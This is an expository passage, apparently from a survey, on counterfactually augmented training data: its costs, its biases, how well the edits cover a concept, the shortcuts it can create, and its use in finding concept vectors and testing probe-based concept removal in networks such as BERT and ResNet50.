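An overall accuracy score can also hide a new kind of mistake. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* compares classifiers trained on originals with classifiers trained on data in which edits replaced some of the originals. One test uses both sexist and harmless posts from other sources, all containing gendered words. The table shows the results for BERT.

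| Training data | Sexist posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 64% | 16% | 0.57 |
| Originals and edits | 33% | 37% | 0.65 |

Macro F1 gives each class a score that reflects both missed posts and wrongly flagged ones, then averages the two scores. It improved on this set of 1,178 sexist and 1,046 harmless posts. The classifier caught about 365 more sexist posts, but it also wrongly flagged about 220 more harmless ones, and it flagged roughly twice as many posts in total. Part of the improvement may therefore come from labeling posts of any kind as sexist more often. The share of sexist posts in the training data also rose, from 44% to 50%.

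The paper's explanation is that many edits remove sexism by changing a gendered word, which teaches the classifier to treat such words as signs of sexism. But women use the same words when they report harassment. If so, the pairs taught the classifier a feature of sexism that isn't enough on its own to identify it.

Training with edits gave mixed results for hate speech detection. On HateCheck, a set of deliberately difficult test sentences, it reduced BERT's false-alarm rate from 24% to 8%. BERT stopped misclassifying sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", perhaps because 55% of the training edits changed emotional words. But on real posts that mention identities, its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 43%.

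### What the same money buys

If an edit costs less than a new example, edited pairs can be worth collecting even when each text in them improves a classifier no more than an ordinary example does. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, tested this with yes/no questions about a paragraph. Crowd workers expanded 4,000 questions to 17,000 by changing up to four words of a question, usually to reverse the answer.

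Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edited one r units. A group of c questions, made of one original and its edits, then costs

1 + (c − 1)r

If an edited question costs as much as a new one (r = 1), a budget of 1,500 units buys 375 groups of four, or 1,500 questions, the same number as without editing. If it costs about a third as much (r = 0.33), each group costs about 2 units and the budget buys about 750 groups, or 3,000 questions.

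When an edit costs as much as a new question (r = 1), the same budget buys training sets of equal size. In that comparison, the proportion of edits made no difference for RoBERTa on two of the three test sets. Khashabi and colleagues conclude that edits are competitive with new questions, while Huang and colleagues describe the same results as similar or worse. Edits gave better results for the same budget once r fell to about 0.6. At r = 0.33, training on them raised accuracy by about 10% on questions that experts had edited and 5% on unedited questions from another dataset.

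That 5% is about 13 of the 260 questions in the second test set. The 0.33 is also uncertain because, although each edited question cost $0.20, the $0.60 for a new one is an estimate of typical pay.

For natural language inference, editing saved no time. Bowman and colleagues had professional annotators write 8,500 examples by each of several methods. In the standard method, annotators see a premise and write three hypotheses, one for each label, in empty boxes. In two other versions, the boxes already contain text to edit, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from Wikipedia. All three methods took three to four minutes per premise, so the comparison is between datasets of equal size that took about the same time to write.

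| Method | Accuracy from hypotheses alone | Accuracy on MNLI | Average on eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 57.9% | 81.5% | 72.2 |
| Editing a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 79.8% | 69.6 |
| Editing a similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.6% | 70.3 |

The last column gives RoBERTa's score after further training on tasks such as question answering. Without the inference data, it scored 67.3. Editing greatly weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut, as it did for Kaushik and colleagues, but training on the edited data was less useful for other tasks. This experiment tests editing as a way to write data rather than testing counterfactual pairs, because the annotators weren't reversing the label of an existing example.

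Kaushik's workers took about four minutes to write one revised sentence, while Bowman's annotators wrote three or more new hypotheses in the same time. At that rate, annotators would have written 20,000 to 27,000 new examples in the roughly 440 hours spent on the 6,660 revisions. The equal-size comparison by Huang and colleagues therefore favored the edited pairs.

Pairs look even more expensive for sentiment, where nobody has to write the ordinary examples. The 1,707 revised training reviews cost about $1,110 at $0.65 each. CEBaB's annotators received 3.5 cents per judgment, and at that rate the same money would buy more than 31,000 single labels. Film reviews are longer and might cost more to label, but many come with a star rating that serves as a free label. A fair comparison at equal cost would therefore set the 3,400 paired texts against tens of thousands of ordinary ones. The closest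 available comparison uses a classifier trained on 19,000 original reviews, which did better than the one trained on pairs when tested on original reviews and worse on revised ones. Kaushik and colleagues didn't test that classifier on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp, where the result would matter most.

### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining makes a classifier less dependent on the quirks of a small training set, which is probably why BERT lost so much less accuracy on revised reviews than the Bi-LSTM. Pretrained classifiers might therefore gain little from edited pairs. On the balanced sentiment tests, BERT still gained slightly more from pairs than a Bi-LSTM did. But RoBERTa gained nothing from them on language inference when the training sets were the same size, and little or nothing on yes/no questions.

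Most recent studies don't show whether edited pairs train a classifier better than the same number of ordinary labeled texts, because they add edits to the training data instead of substituting them. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares BERT trained on 500 texts with BERT trained on those texts plus their counterfactuals, and *iFlip* (2026) uses the same design. Rafiuddin and colleagues report that adding edits from their system raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% on ordinary reviews and from 62.8% to 74.6% on counterfactual pairs. Edits from a plain prompt raised accuracy on the pairs only to 68.7%. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, added edits generally improved topic classifiers on counterfactuals written by people, and edits in several languages helped more than edits in one. All of these improvements could partly reflect the larger amount of data, and the biggest ones are on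 tests that resemble the added texts.

*Macro* (2026) is closer to current practice because it uses the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to write the edits. On two topic datasets, fine-tuning on ordinary labels had already achieved most of the possible improvement. Adding edits from the paper's own method to the original examples raised accuracy slightly on both datasets, while adding edits from a simpler method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.

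Large language models can also serve as judges of whether an answer meets a criterion. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a way to train small judges on pairs and reports that it improves them. One model rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict flips, and another compares the two answers in both orders. A pair enters the training data only if both comparisons agree with the original label.

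*COFFEQA*, an October 2026 paper on training language models to answer questions, still says that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models "has received limited attention".

The evidence that edited pairs have an advantage over ordinary labeled datasets of the same size comes from BERT and earlier networks, and mostly from sentiment classification. It is unknown whether this advantage holds for current large models.

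### Learning from the "wrong" labels

An experiment with images complicates the idea that pairs teach a classifier the concept that their labels name. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, used pictures of land birds and water birds, in which most water birds appear in front of water. They trained a classifier on the pictures and then altered each picture x to make that classifier predict a target class t. The altered picture x′ minimizes

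‖x′ − x‖² + γL(x′, t) − τq(x′, t) + β‖x′ − x‖₀

The first term keeps the change small, and L is low when the classifier predicts t. The estimate q is high when the picture resembles typical members of t, and the last term counts the altered values. The constants γ, τ and β balance these aims.

Sadiku and colleagues labelled each altered picture with its target class, although a person would still see the original bird. They trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. "Worst group" in the table is the accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, such as water birds on land, which had 56 training pictures.

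| Training pictures | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial changes, target labels | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| Small changes without the plausibility term, target labels | 88.6% | 63.0% |
| Plausible changes, target labels | 86.5% | 76.1% |

The new classifier recognized birds almost as well as one trained on correct labels, and it relied less on the background. The researchers say they chose the targets at random so that a picture's visible content would not predict its label. (With two classes, a random target would be correct about half the time, but their formal definition requires it always to be wrong.) The alteration did predict the label, though it is so faint that the paper magnifies it 40 times to make it visible.

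The second classifier could learn about birds because the alterations carried information from the first, which had learned from correct labels. A human editor instead supplies knowledge that the network may not have. In both cases, a classifier can learn from whatever the changes have in common, even if a reader would not notice it or would disagree with the new label. Higher accuracy after training on edited pairs therefore does not prove that the edits changed the intended concept.

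## How many kinds of edit a dataset needs

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show how a correct edit can teach a classifier too little. In their example, a premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it, but changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis contradict the premise. Only the verb differs, so every other word appears once with each label, and a classifier that counts words gives those words no weight. It will then miss a contradiction created by changing "two" to "three". A classifier trained on ordinary labeled examples might have learned to use the number.

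A concept can be expressed in many ways, but a set of edits defines only the ones it includes. The number it includes is the dataset's *coverage*. If every editor criticizes the food by replacing "excellent" with "terrible", coverage is poor, because real diners also criticize food in other ways, such as saying that they sent the lobster back.

### Why an unedited feature looks spurious

Joshi and He explain the problem with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a text consists of two groups of numbers. The robust features x_r have the same relation to the label everywhere, while the relation between the spurious features x_s and the label may change in another collection:

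x_r = yμ_r + noise

x_s = yμ_s + noise

The noise is independent with variance 1. If μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, the two groups predict the label equally well, and a regression trained on the originals weights them equally, with weights (μ_r/3, μ_s/3). A regression that ignored the spurious features would have weights (μ_r/2, 0).

An edit adds a vector z to the features and reverses the label. The ideal edit moves the robust features to the average of the opposite class and leaves the spurious ones unchanged, so z = (−2yμ_r, 0). This removes the spurious features' correlation with y, as in Kaushik and colleagues' linear model, and the regression recovers the weights (μ_r/2, 0) exactly.

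Now suppose there are two kinds of robust feature, verbs and numbers, and editors change only the verbs. The numbers and the spurious features stay the same while the label reverses, so the regression gives them all a weight of zero. Whether the benefit of ignoring the spurious features outweighs the loss of a useful feature depends on a, the share of the squared robust signal that belongs to the edited features.

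Joshi and He define a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its output and that of the ideal regression, on texts where the spurious features are pure noise. Their Proposition 1 states that incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits if a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. This threshold appears to be wrong. The proof in the appendix sets the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features to zero, but both follow the label, so they are correlated. Including that correlation gives an error of

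(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

compared with 1/6, or about 0.17, for no edits. The threshold is then a = 0.5. If the edits reach a quarter of the signal, the error is 0.30 (0.45 by the paper's formula), so they do harm on either calculation. If they reach 60% of it, the error is 0.125, and the edits help although the proposition says that they should hurt.

The paper doesn't give accuracies for this model, but they follow from the same set-up and lead to the same threshold.

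| Training data | Accuracy when spurious features are noise |
|---|---|
| Originals only | 76% |
| Pairs that edit all the robust features | 84% |
| Pairs that all edit the same quarter of the signal | 69% |
| Pairs that all edit the same half of the signal | 76% |
| Pairs that edit one half or the other, in equal numbers | 83% |

The edits in the last two rows are equally small. Dividing them between verbs and numbers recovers nearly all the benefit of complete edits, because each of these features changes with the label in some pairs and the spurious features never do. So in principle, a dataset can have both small edits and good coverage, as long as different pairs make different changes.

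The harm from narrow edits also depends on where people use the classifier. If the spurious correlation reverses, the classifier trained on originals falls to 50%, while the one trained on a quarter of the signal reaches 69%. If the correlation persists, the classifier trained on originals reaches 92%.

### Training on one type of edit

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the language-inference edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected into six types. Only the three most common types had enough edits for training. For each of these, they trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of that type, then tested it on pairs of every type. For comparison, they also trained RoBERTa on 1,400 unedited examples. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs, in percent.

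| Type of edit in the test | Unedited | Word replacements | Insertions | Phrase replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement ("swimming" to "running") | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Insertion ("the tall man") | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Phrase replacement ("saw" to "had just met") | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Quantity ("many" to "three") | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negation | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
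| Deletion | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions gave the clearest result. Accuracy was 79.3% on other insertions but only 67.8% on word replacements, below the 75.2% achieved by training on unedited data. Accuracy on deletions rose, perhaps because reversing an insertion gives a deletion. Accuracy on negation fell by 14 points, but that test has only 80 examples, so this is a difference of about 11.

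The evidence of harm from the other two types is weaker than it appears in the table. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, the unedited baseline scored lower than before on all six tests. Classifiers trained on word replacements or phrase replacements beat it on every type of edit, but the one trained on insertions still did worse than the baseline on four. Each classifier also did better on its own type of edit than the other two did, which supports the idea that classifiers learn mainly about the features that were edited.

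Results were similar for yes/no questions. With 683 negation edits in a training set of 9,427 questions, accuracy on negation rose from 62.6% to 72.9%, but accuracy on word replacements fell from 65.8% to 63.2%. With 683 word replacements instead, accuracy improved on all five types of edit tested.

Unedited examples can make up for a lack of variety in the edits. When Joshi and He trained classifiers on 7,000 language-inference examples, 10% of which were edits of one type, no classifier fell more than 1.5 points below the baseline on any test. The classifiers presumably learned the features that the edits did not change from the unedited examples.

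Joshi and He also added edit types one at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI, the inference dataset drawn from other sources, rose with the number of types. Adding more pairs without controlling their type helped less. Pairs outperformed unedited data only below about 2,000 examples, and for yes/no questions, adding more pairs lowered the score on a different dataset. Joshi and He infer that later edits mostly repeat the types already present, though they don't count the new types that appear as the dataset grows.

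### When a repeated edit becomes a shortcut

Narrow edits can also create false clues. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits strengthen the association between negation and contradiction, and Joshi and He tested this. Contradiction was already the most common label among original examples whose hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "n't", and adding the edited examples raised its share.

Accordingly, classifiers trained on the pairs scored lower on the "and false is not true" test, with 49.6% accuracy compared with 57.5% for those trained on the same amount of unedited data. On ordinary MNLI examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, they scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for those trained on unedited data.

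The edits also strengthened a second shortcut, based on word overlap. When more than 90% of a hypothesis's words appear in the premise, the hypothesis is usually implied, and the edits made this even more common. Both classifiers scored below 10% on a challenge set of overlapping sentences that are not implied, so that test could show little further damage.

Language models often add "not" too, especially, according to *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, in languages with simple, explicit negation such as English and German.

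Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a simple test for such clues. Suppose a word appears in n texts, and a proportion p of them are positive in a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. The test statistic is

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

If 60 of the 100 reviews that contain "gripping" are positive, z is 2, but if 540 of 900 are, z is 6, although the proportion is the same. With a vocabulary of 28,000 words, the threshold for z must be about 5 to keep chance results out. CORE's high scores for "great" and "bad" in human revisions come from this test.

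In a set of complete pairs with two labels, a word that the editor leaves alone appears once with each label, so it adds nothing to z. Only words that editors repeatedly add or remove can have a large z, and listing the words that do shows what a model can learn from the pairs.

Gardner and colleagues also recommend that about half of all edits leave the correct label unchanged. Their theorem applies to datasets made only of edited texts, and it assumes that words and edits vary independently, which they admit is unrealistic for human editing. For the median word, the expert edits to yes/no questions changed the answer 43% of the time, close to the recommended half, and hardly any words in the edited questions still predicted the answer. The edits to film reviews always reversed the verdict, and words predicted it about as strongly in the edited reviews as in the originals.

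Keeping both members of each pair already balances the unedited words across labels. Edits that preserve the label help with the words the editor adds. If some of these edits add "not" without changing the label, a classifier can't treat every "not" as a sign of contradiction.

### Small edits and varied edits

Small edits leave little room for off-target changes, but Wen and colleagues warned that they tend to reuse the same few words. Asking editors for more variety makes off-target changes more likely. For example, an editor who turns "excellent lobster" into a story about sending back a cold plate adds a new way to criticize food, but also a complaint about temperature and perhaps one about the kitchen.

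In the linear model, variety between pairs is enough, so each edit can stay small. Small edits work for language inference, where changing either the verb or the number is enough to create a contradiction. They work less well for film reviews, because reversing only one of several favourable remarks leaves the verdict unclear. Such texts need either larger edits or a narrower concept, such as one of CEBaB's aspects.

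### Encouraging variety

One remedy is to show editors words they might not have thought of. *CORE* searches a large collection for sentences likely to have the opposite label, extracts their main words and gives them to GPT-3 to use in an edit. Given the hypothesis "My taxes are $135", GPT-3 alone writes "My taxes are not $135", but with the retrieved words it writes "My taxes are probably over $135".

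Retrieval reduced the share of recognized negation edits from 15% to 7%. On HANS, a challenge set that tests whether classifiers rely on overlapping words, a classifier trained without edits scored 68.2%. Adding GPT-3's unassisted edits lowered the score to 64.4%, while adding the edits made with retrieval raised it to 72.6%. When an ordinary keyword search replaced the trained retrieval system, the score fell to 60.5%, so unfamiliar words alone don't help.

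People also made much larger edits when they saw retrieved examples. Across 200 sentence pairs, the word-overlap score fell from 0.31 to 0.09, and the edit distance rose from 0.48 to 0.77 on a scale where 1 is a complete change. *CORE* treats the lower overlap as a gain in diversity. But its film-review version of the score compares each edit with its own original. If the score for sentence pairs works the same way, the lower overlap shows that people changed more of each original, not that their edits differed more from one another.

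Looser edits are another option. Howard and colleagues compared training on closer and looser versions of their own machine edits. The closer version gave higher accuracy on expert-edited film reviews (89.3% versus 88.4%), tweets (77.7% versus 77.0%) and Amazon reviews (92.0% versus 91.5%), and about the same accuracy on Yelp. When they dropped the requirement to keep the original's main concepts, accuracy fell on nearly every test.

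They conclude that the best degree of similarity lies between minimal edits and unrelated text. The evidence that pairs can be too dissimilar is good, because the same generator produced the edits on both sides of the comparison. The evidence that minimal edits are too similar is weaker. It comes mainly from automatic word-swapping systems, whose edits may have been poor because they often failed to change the sentiment, not because they were small.

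Writing several edits of each original doesn't guarantee variety. Howard and colleagues increased the number of edits from 4,732 to 7,489 by varying a setting that controls length. Accuracy on expert-edited film reviews rose steadily, but accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off. More edits by one method may repeat the same kinds of change, so a builder would do better to use a different type of edit for each version of an original.

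These remedies often produce mislabeled edits, which matters more for defining a concept than for training a classifier. In a manual check, about 40% of *CORE*'s edits had the wrong label. Howard and colleagues checked 50 edits from one version of their system and found that only about half had changed the sentiment. Training can still benefit from such data, but people would need to relabel all of it before it could be used to define sentiment.

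More recent work has mostly tried to choose better edits or to change the training method:

- Rafiuddin and colleagues found that edits from a fixed word list raised accuracy on counterfactual test pairs by only 1.3 points, compared with almost 12 for their own system. Since that system also checks its edits, variety may explain only part of the difference.
- *SALAD* (2025) tells a language model which parts of speech to change, having selected the ones that matter most to a classifier's accuracy. This keeps edits small, but if the classifier ignores numbers, the selection may leave them out too.
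- Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, leave the pairs alone and add a contrastive term to training, which compares the representations of different texts. They prove that such a term can encourage a classifier to use features beyond the edited ones. It can't tell the classifier which of those features are genuine.

Editing in several languages may add less variety than it seems to. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, models changed similar words in English, German and Spanish, though their edits in Arabic and Swahili differed more.

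### Measuring coverage

No study gives a minimum number of edit types. The linear model suggests this is because the important factor is how much of the concept's expression the edits cover, and two common types may cover more than five rare ones. A dataset builder can still check for gaps in several ways.

Counting types is the easiest. If a proportion pₖ of the edits belongs to type k, the effective number of types is

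exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

The effective number of edit types equals six if six types are equally common and one if a single type accounts for all the edits. Joshi and He's counts for language inference give 4.4 out of six, because 40% of the edits are phrase replacements and only 3% are negations.

However, this measure can miss a lot. *CORE*'s edits and GPT-3's unassisted edits score almost the same, at 4.9 and 4.8 out of seven recognized types, but 49% of *CORE*'s edits and 37% of GPT-3's fit no type and are excluded. The types are also grammatical, so they capture little about meaning. Replacing "excellent" with "terrible" a thousand times counts the same as making a thousand different replacements.

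Clustering can find groups that nobody has named. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) turns generated chest X-rays into vectors with a pretrained network, clusters the vectors and calculates how evenly they are spread. Newly generated images were more diverse than edits of existing ones, especially when few of the training images had labels. For text pairs, clustering the difference between the two vectors in each pair would make more sense, because varied originals can make repetitive edits look diverse.

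The word test can reveal omissions if a builder also has ordinary labelled texts. Words that strongly predict the label in those texts but have a z near zero in the pairs are words that editors rarely changed. In film reviews, editors are right to leave "horror" unchanged, but leaving "refund" unchanged is probably an omission. A person has to make this distinction because neither dataset shows which words the editors should have changed.

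The most direct way to check whether a dataset has enough types of edit is to hold out one type, train a classifier on the rest and test it on the missing type. If it does worse on that type than a classifier trained on the same number of unedited texts, the other types don't cover it. Repeating this for every type, with several samples of unedited texts for the baseline, would show which gaps matter. This check can't detect a way of expressing the concept that no editor has tried, so some test edits should come from people who haven't seen the existing ones.

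Builders could also choose edits by how a network responds, as *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) does for robots. The method generates changes to a scene that should not affect the robot's task, finds those that alter the robot's actions, and selects examples that cover different kinds of response. This is an efficient way to repair one system, but using it to define a human concept would make the choice of edits depend on the network under study.

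## Measuring concepts in networks with edited pairs and with ordinary labels

Researchers also use edited pairs to study trained networks. They often start by finding a concept vector, the direction in a network's activations that represents a concept such as praise of the food. If the vector also partly represents good service, an experiment that uses it to measure the effect of food will partly measure the effect of service.

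### Two ways to find a concept vector

With ordinary labels, a researcher runs the network on reviews that praise or criticize the food and records the activations z for each. The researcher then fits a linear probe, choosing a vector v and a number b so that v · z + b is positive for praise and negative for criticism, and uses v as the concept vector. A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of the critical reviews from that of the favourable ones.

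With edited pairs, the researcher subtracts the activation of each review's critical version from that of its favourable version, then averages the differences. This gives the same vector as subtracting the critical group's average from the favourable group's. Edited pairs help control for confounders because every restaurant and waiter appears in both groups, not because the subtraction is done within pairs.

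Suppose a network represents each review by two numbers, one for food and one for service, and a collection contains four kinds of review:

| Review | (Food, service) | After reversing the food |
|---|---|---|
| A: mild praise of the food, good service | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| B: strong praise of the food, bad service | (3, −1) | (−3, −1) |
| C: mild criticism of the food, bad service | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
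| D: strong criticism of the food, good service | (−3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The food number alone separates praise (A and B) from criticism (C and D). But a common kind of probe, the maximum-margin classifier, uses the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples. A boundary based only on food is 1 unit from the nearest examples, A and C. A boundary that weights food and service equally is 1.41 units from all four, so the probe uses that one. The resulting concept vector is 45 degrees away from the food axis, even though the probe classifies all four examples correctly.

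The difference of averages depends on how common each kind of review is. If A makes up 80% of the favourable reviews and C makes up 80% of the critical ones, the vector is (2.8, 1.2), about 23 degrees from the correct direction. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the vector is (4, 0), which is correct.

The edits in the last column change only the food number, so every difference within a pair lies along the food axis. A maximum-margin probe trained on all eight texts also gives no weight to service, because mild praise and mild criticism now each occur with both good and bad service.

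Now suppose the network predicts the tip, and its output is the service number. Moving the activations one unit along the food axis doesn't change the prediction, but moving them one unit along the 45-degree vector raises it by 0.71. A researcher using that vector to represent food would wrongly conclude that the network bases tips partly on food.

An edited pair gives the correct vector only if the edit changes nothing but the target concept. An editor who turns C into A, improving the service along with the food, produces a difference of (2, 2), which is again 45 degrees off. A habit of always making reviews longer is less harmful if equal numbers of edits go from criticism to praise and from praise to criticism, because the added length then cancels in the average. It can't cancel in a dataset edited in only one direction, such as the sexist messages that crowd workers made non-sexist,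 so a vector from those pairs may partly represent whether a message was rewritten.

### Removing a concept with a faulty probe

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the problem in the four-review example is general. They assume that the activations keep the concept and the main task in separate coordinates, and that the concept's coordinates alone classify every example correctly. Even under these favourable conditions, a maximum-margin probe will also use the main-task coordinates if they predict the concept among the examples nearest the boundary, as service does for A and C. A logistic regression probe approaches the same solution if it is trained long enough on separable data.

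Their main concern is methods that use probes to remove a concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a probe, removes the part of every activation that lies along the probe's vector, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. In the example, the first removal turns A and C into (0, 0), B into (2, −2) and D into (−2, 2). The tip predictor can no longer distinguish A's good service from C's bad service, although its predictions never depended on food. The step also fails to remove the concept, because B and D still differ in food. A second probe would find that difference, and removing it would reduce every review to (0, 0).

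Amnesic probing treats a drop in accuracy after such a removal as evidence that the network used the concept. The tip predictor's accuracy would drop, and amnesic probing would count this as evidence that it uses food.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on four datasets:

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise | Negation words |
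| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Whether a tweet is positive or negative | Author's race |
| Artificial sentences | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Sentence length |

They first trained each classifier only on texts with the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help it predict the label. INLP should therefore have left its accuracy unchanged, but when the concept and the task were correlated in the data given to INLP, accuracy eventually fell to chance on MNLI and the artificial sentences and below 60% on the tweets. The stronger the correlation, the faster INLP removed the information the classifier relied on.

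Stopping as soon as accuracy drops doesn't solve this. On artificial sentences in which length and the label agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy started to fall after several removals. By then, INLP had increased the classifier's dependence on length, the concept it was supposed to remove: changing a sentence's length altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

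Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains a network to do its task while making a probe for the concept fail. This reduced the network's reliance on negation in MNLI but didn't eliminate it, and produced no significant reduction on the other datasets.

The experiments make the warning more convincing because they don't depend on the proofs' assumptions of fixed activations and a particular kind of probe. But they are about removing concepts, and a vector that is unsafe for repeated removal may be good enough for a rough comparison of two networks.

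The experiments also suggest that edits aren't always necessary. On MNLI, INLP did not reduce the classifier to chance when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated, and researchers can remove that correlation by choosing which labelled texts to include. Kumar and colleagues similarly train a clean probe for comparison using only texts with the same task label. Selecting texts this way requires somebody to have noticed the correlation and labelled the attributes involved, while an edit can also hold unlabelled attributes fixed.

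They suggest counterfactual data as an alternative to probe-based removal. Training would encourage the classifier to represent both texts of an edited pair in the same way. They argue that good pairs would not remove information needed for the task, but warn that the result depends on how varied the edits are and whether they cover every aspect of the concept. Their main experiments don't test this suggestion. They also note that for many concepts nobody knows the right change to make in the text, which is why researchers began working on the activations.

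*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recombines activations instead of rewriting the text. It gives the example of a language in which "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even after perfect removal of the direction for grammatical number, the verb still shows whether the subject is singular or plural. Removing all information about number would also mean removing the verb's identity.

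They therefore split each activation into a part along the concept's direction and a remainder, then combine the concept part from one text with the remainder from another. In these combinations, the verb no longer predicts the number. Guerner and colleagues report that intervening on the concept part made INLP and LEACE, a similar removal method, better at estimating concept effects on CEBaB. But the split depends on a direction found by one of these methods, so if that direction mixes food and service, the recombined activations will too.

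### Vectors built from false positives

High accuracy is the usual evidence that a probe has found the right concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much this evidence is worth by building vectors from images that don't contain the concept. They used ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
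2. Run it on more images without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images with and without horses.

Across the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average, and the false-positive probes were right 74% of the time. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

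The accuracy result shows that a vector can detect a concept fairly well without being trained directly on examples of it. This is good evidence against judging a concept vector by accuracy alone.

The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence that ordinary probes rely on backgrounds. The first probe selected the images for the second, so the two vectors would tend to be similar whatever the first had learned. If the first probe responded only to the shape of a horse, it might misclassify cows and donkeys as horses, and a vector built from those images would also resemble the first probe's. The horse images used to train the first probe also indirectly helped the second.

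Other evidence does suggest that the vectors pick up backgrounds. Images generated to match the ordinary vector for "car" contained roads and vegetation. These became much less prominent after the researchers removed the part of the vector shared with its false-positive counterpart. Vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a picture, perhaps as a way of detecting sky.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of whether a vector matches its concept:

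- *Hard accuracy* is accuracy on images in which a random background without the concept has replaced the original one.
- The *segmentation score* is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline.
- *Augmentation robustness* measures how little a change that preserves the concept, such as flipping the picture, moves the activations along the vector. It equals 1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖, averaged over images, where Δz is the change in the activations and v has length 1.

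The table compares several ways of finding a vector. "Outlines" means fitting the vector to the object's outline in each picture, and "pooled" means using the same weights at every position.

| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Probe, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.19 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| Outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 |
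| Outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 |

Chance accuracy is 50%, so the ordinary probe lost most of its advantage over guessing when the backgrounds changed. The artificial look of the edited pictures may explain part of this loss, but it probably isn't the main cause, because the unpooled outline method lost only about four percentage points on the same pictures.

Changing the background is also a kind of edit, but it holds the concept fixed, whereas an edited pair changes only the concept. Both can reveal reliance on a confounder, but the background test works only for confounders that someone has thought to change.

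Augmentation robustness is harder to interpret. Activations have so many dimensions that a random vector is nearly at right angles to almost any change, so it would also score close to 1. A high score is useful only if the vector also detects the concept.

More labelled images made the ordinary probe more accurate but did not improve the difference of averages. If 99 of 100 pictures of horses show grass, the one on a beach hardly changes the average, but a probe can adjust its boundary to fit it. Edited pairs include many such counterexamples by design, so the difference of averages can also work with them.

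Even imperfect vectors contained some of the intended concept. Moving the activations along the vector for "dog" raised ResNet50's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% expected for irrelevant classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found problems with ordinary labels, but they didn't test vectors from edited pairs, so their results don't measure how much edits would help.

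### CEBaB as a test of explanations

CEBaB's edits provide a different kind of check because they show how a network's output changes when one aspect of a review changes. Abraham and colleagues used them to evaluate methods that predict this effect without seeing the edited review. None of the methods used the edited reviews in CEBaB's training set, so the evaluation compared different ways to use ordinary data.

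The simplest method compares matched pairs of original reviews. To estimate how the network's output would change if the food in a review became bad, it takes another original review with bad food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise, then subtracts the output on the first review from the output on the second. Abraham and colleagues included this method as a baseline, and it was the best overall at estimating both the direction and the size of the effects on BERT.

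It did better than the plain difference of averages, which predicts the same effect for every review, and better than TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to a concept vector. It tied with INLP on the direction of the effects. The S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the network's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label. This method equalled the best on one of the measures.

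The methods used different information, so the comparison doesn't show that matching is better in general. Matching and the S-Learner used both the specific change to estimate and labels for all four aspects, which separate classifiers predicted. The difference of averages used the change but not the review's other labels. TCAV used neither, so it couldn't distinguish making the food better from making it worse. INLP can only estimate the effect of removing an aspect, but it was also tested on reversals.

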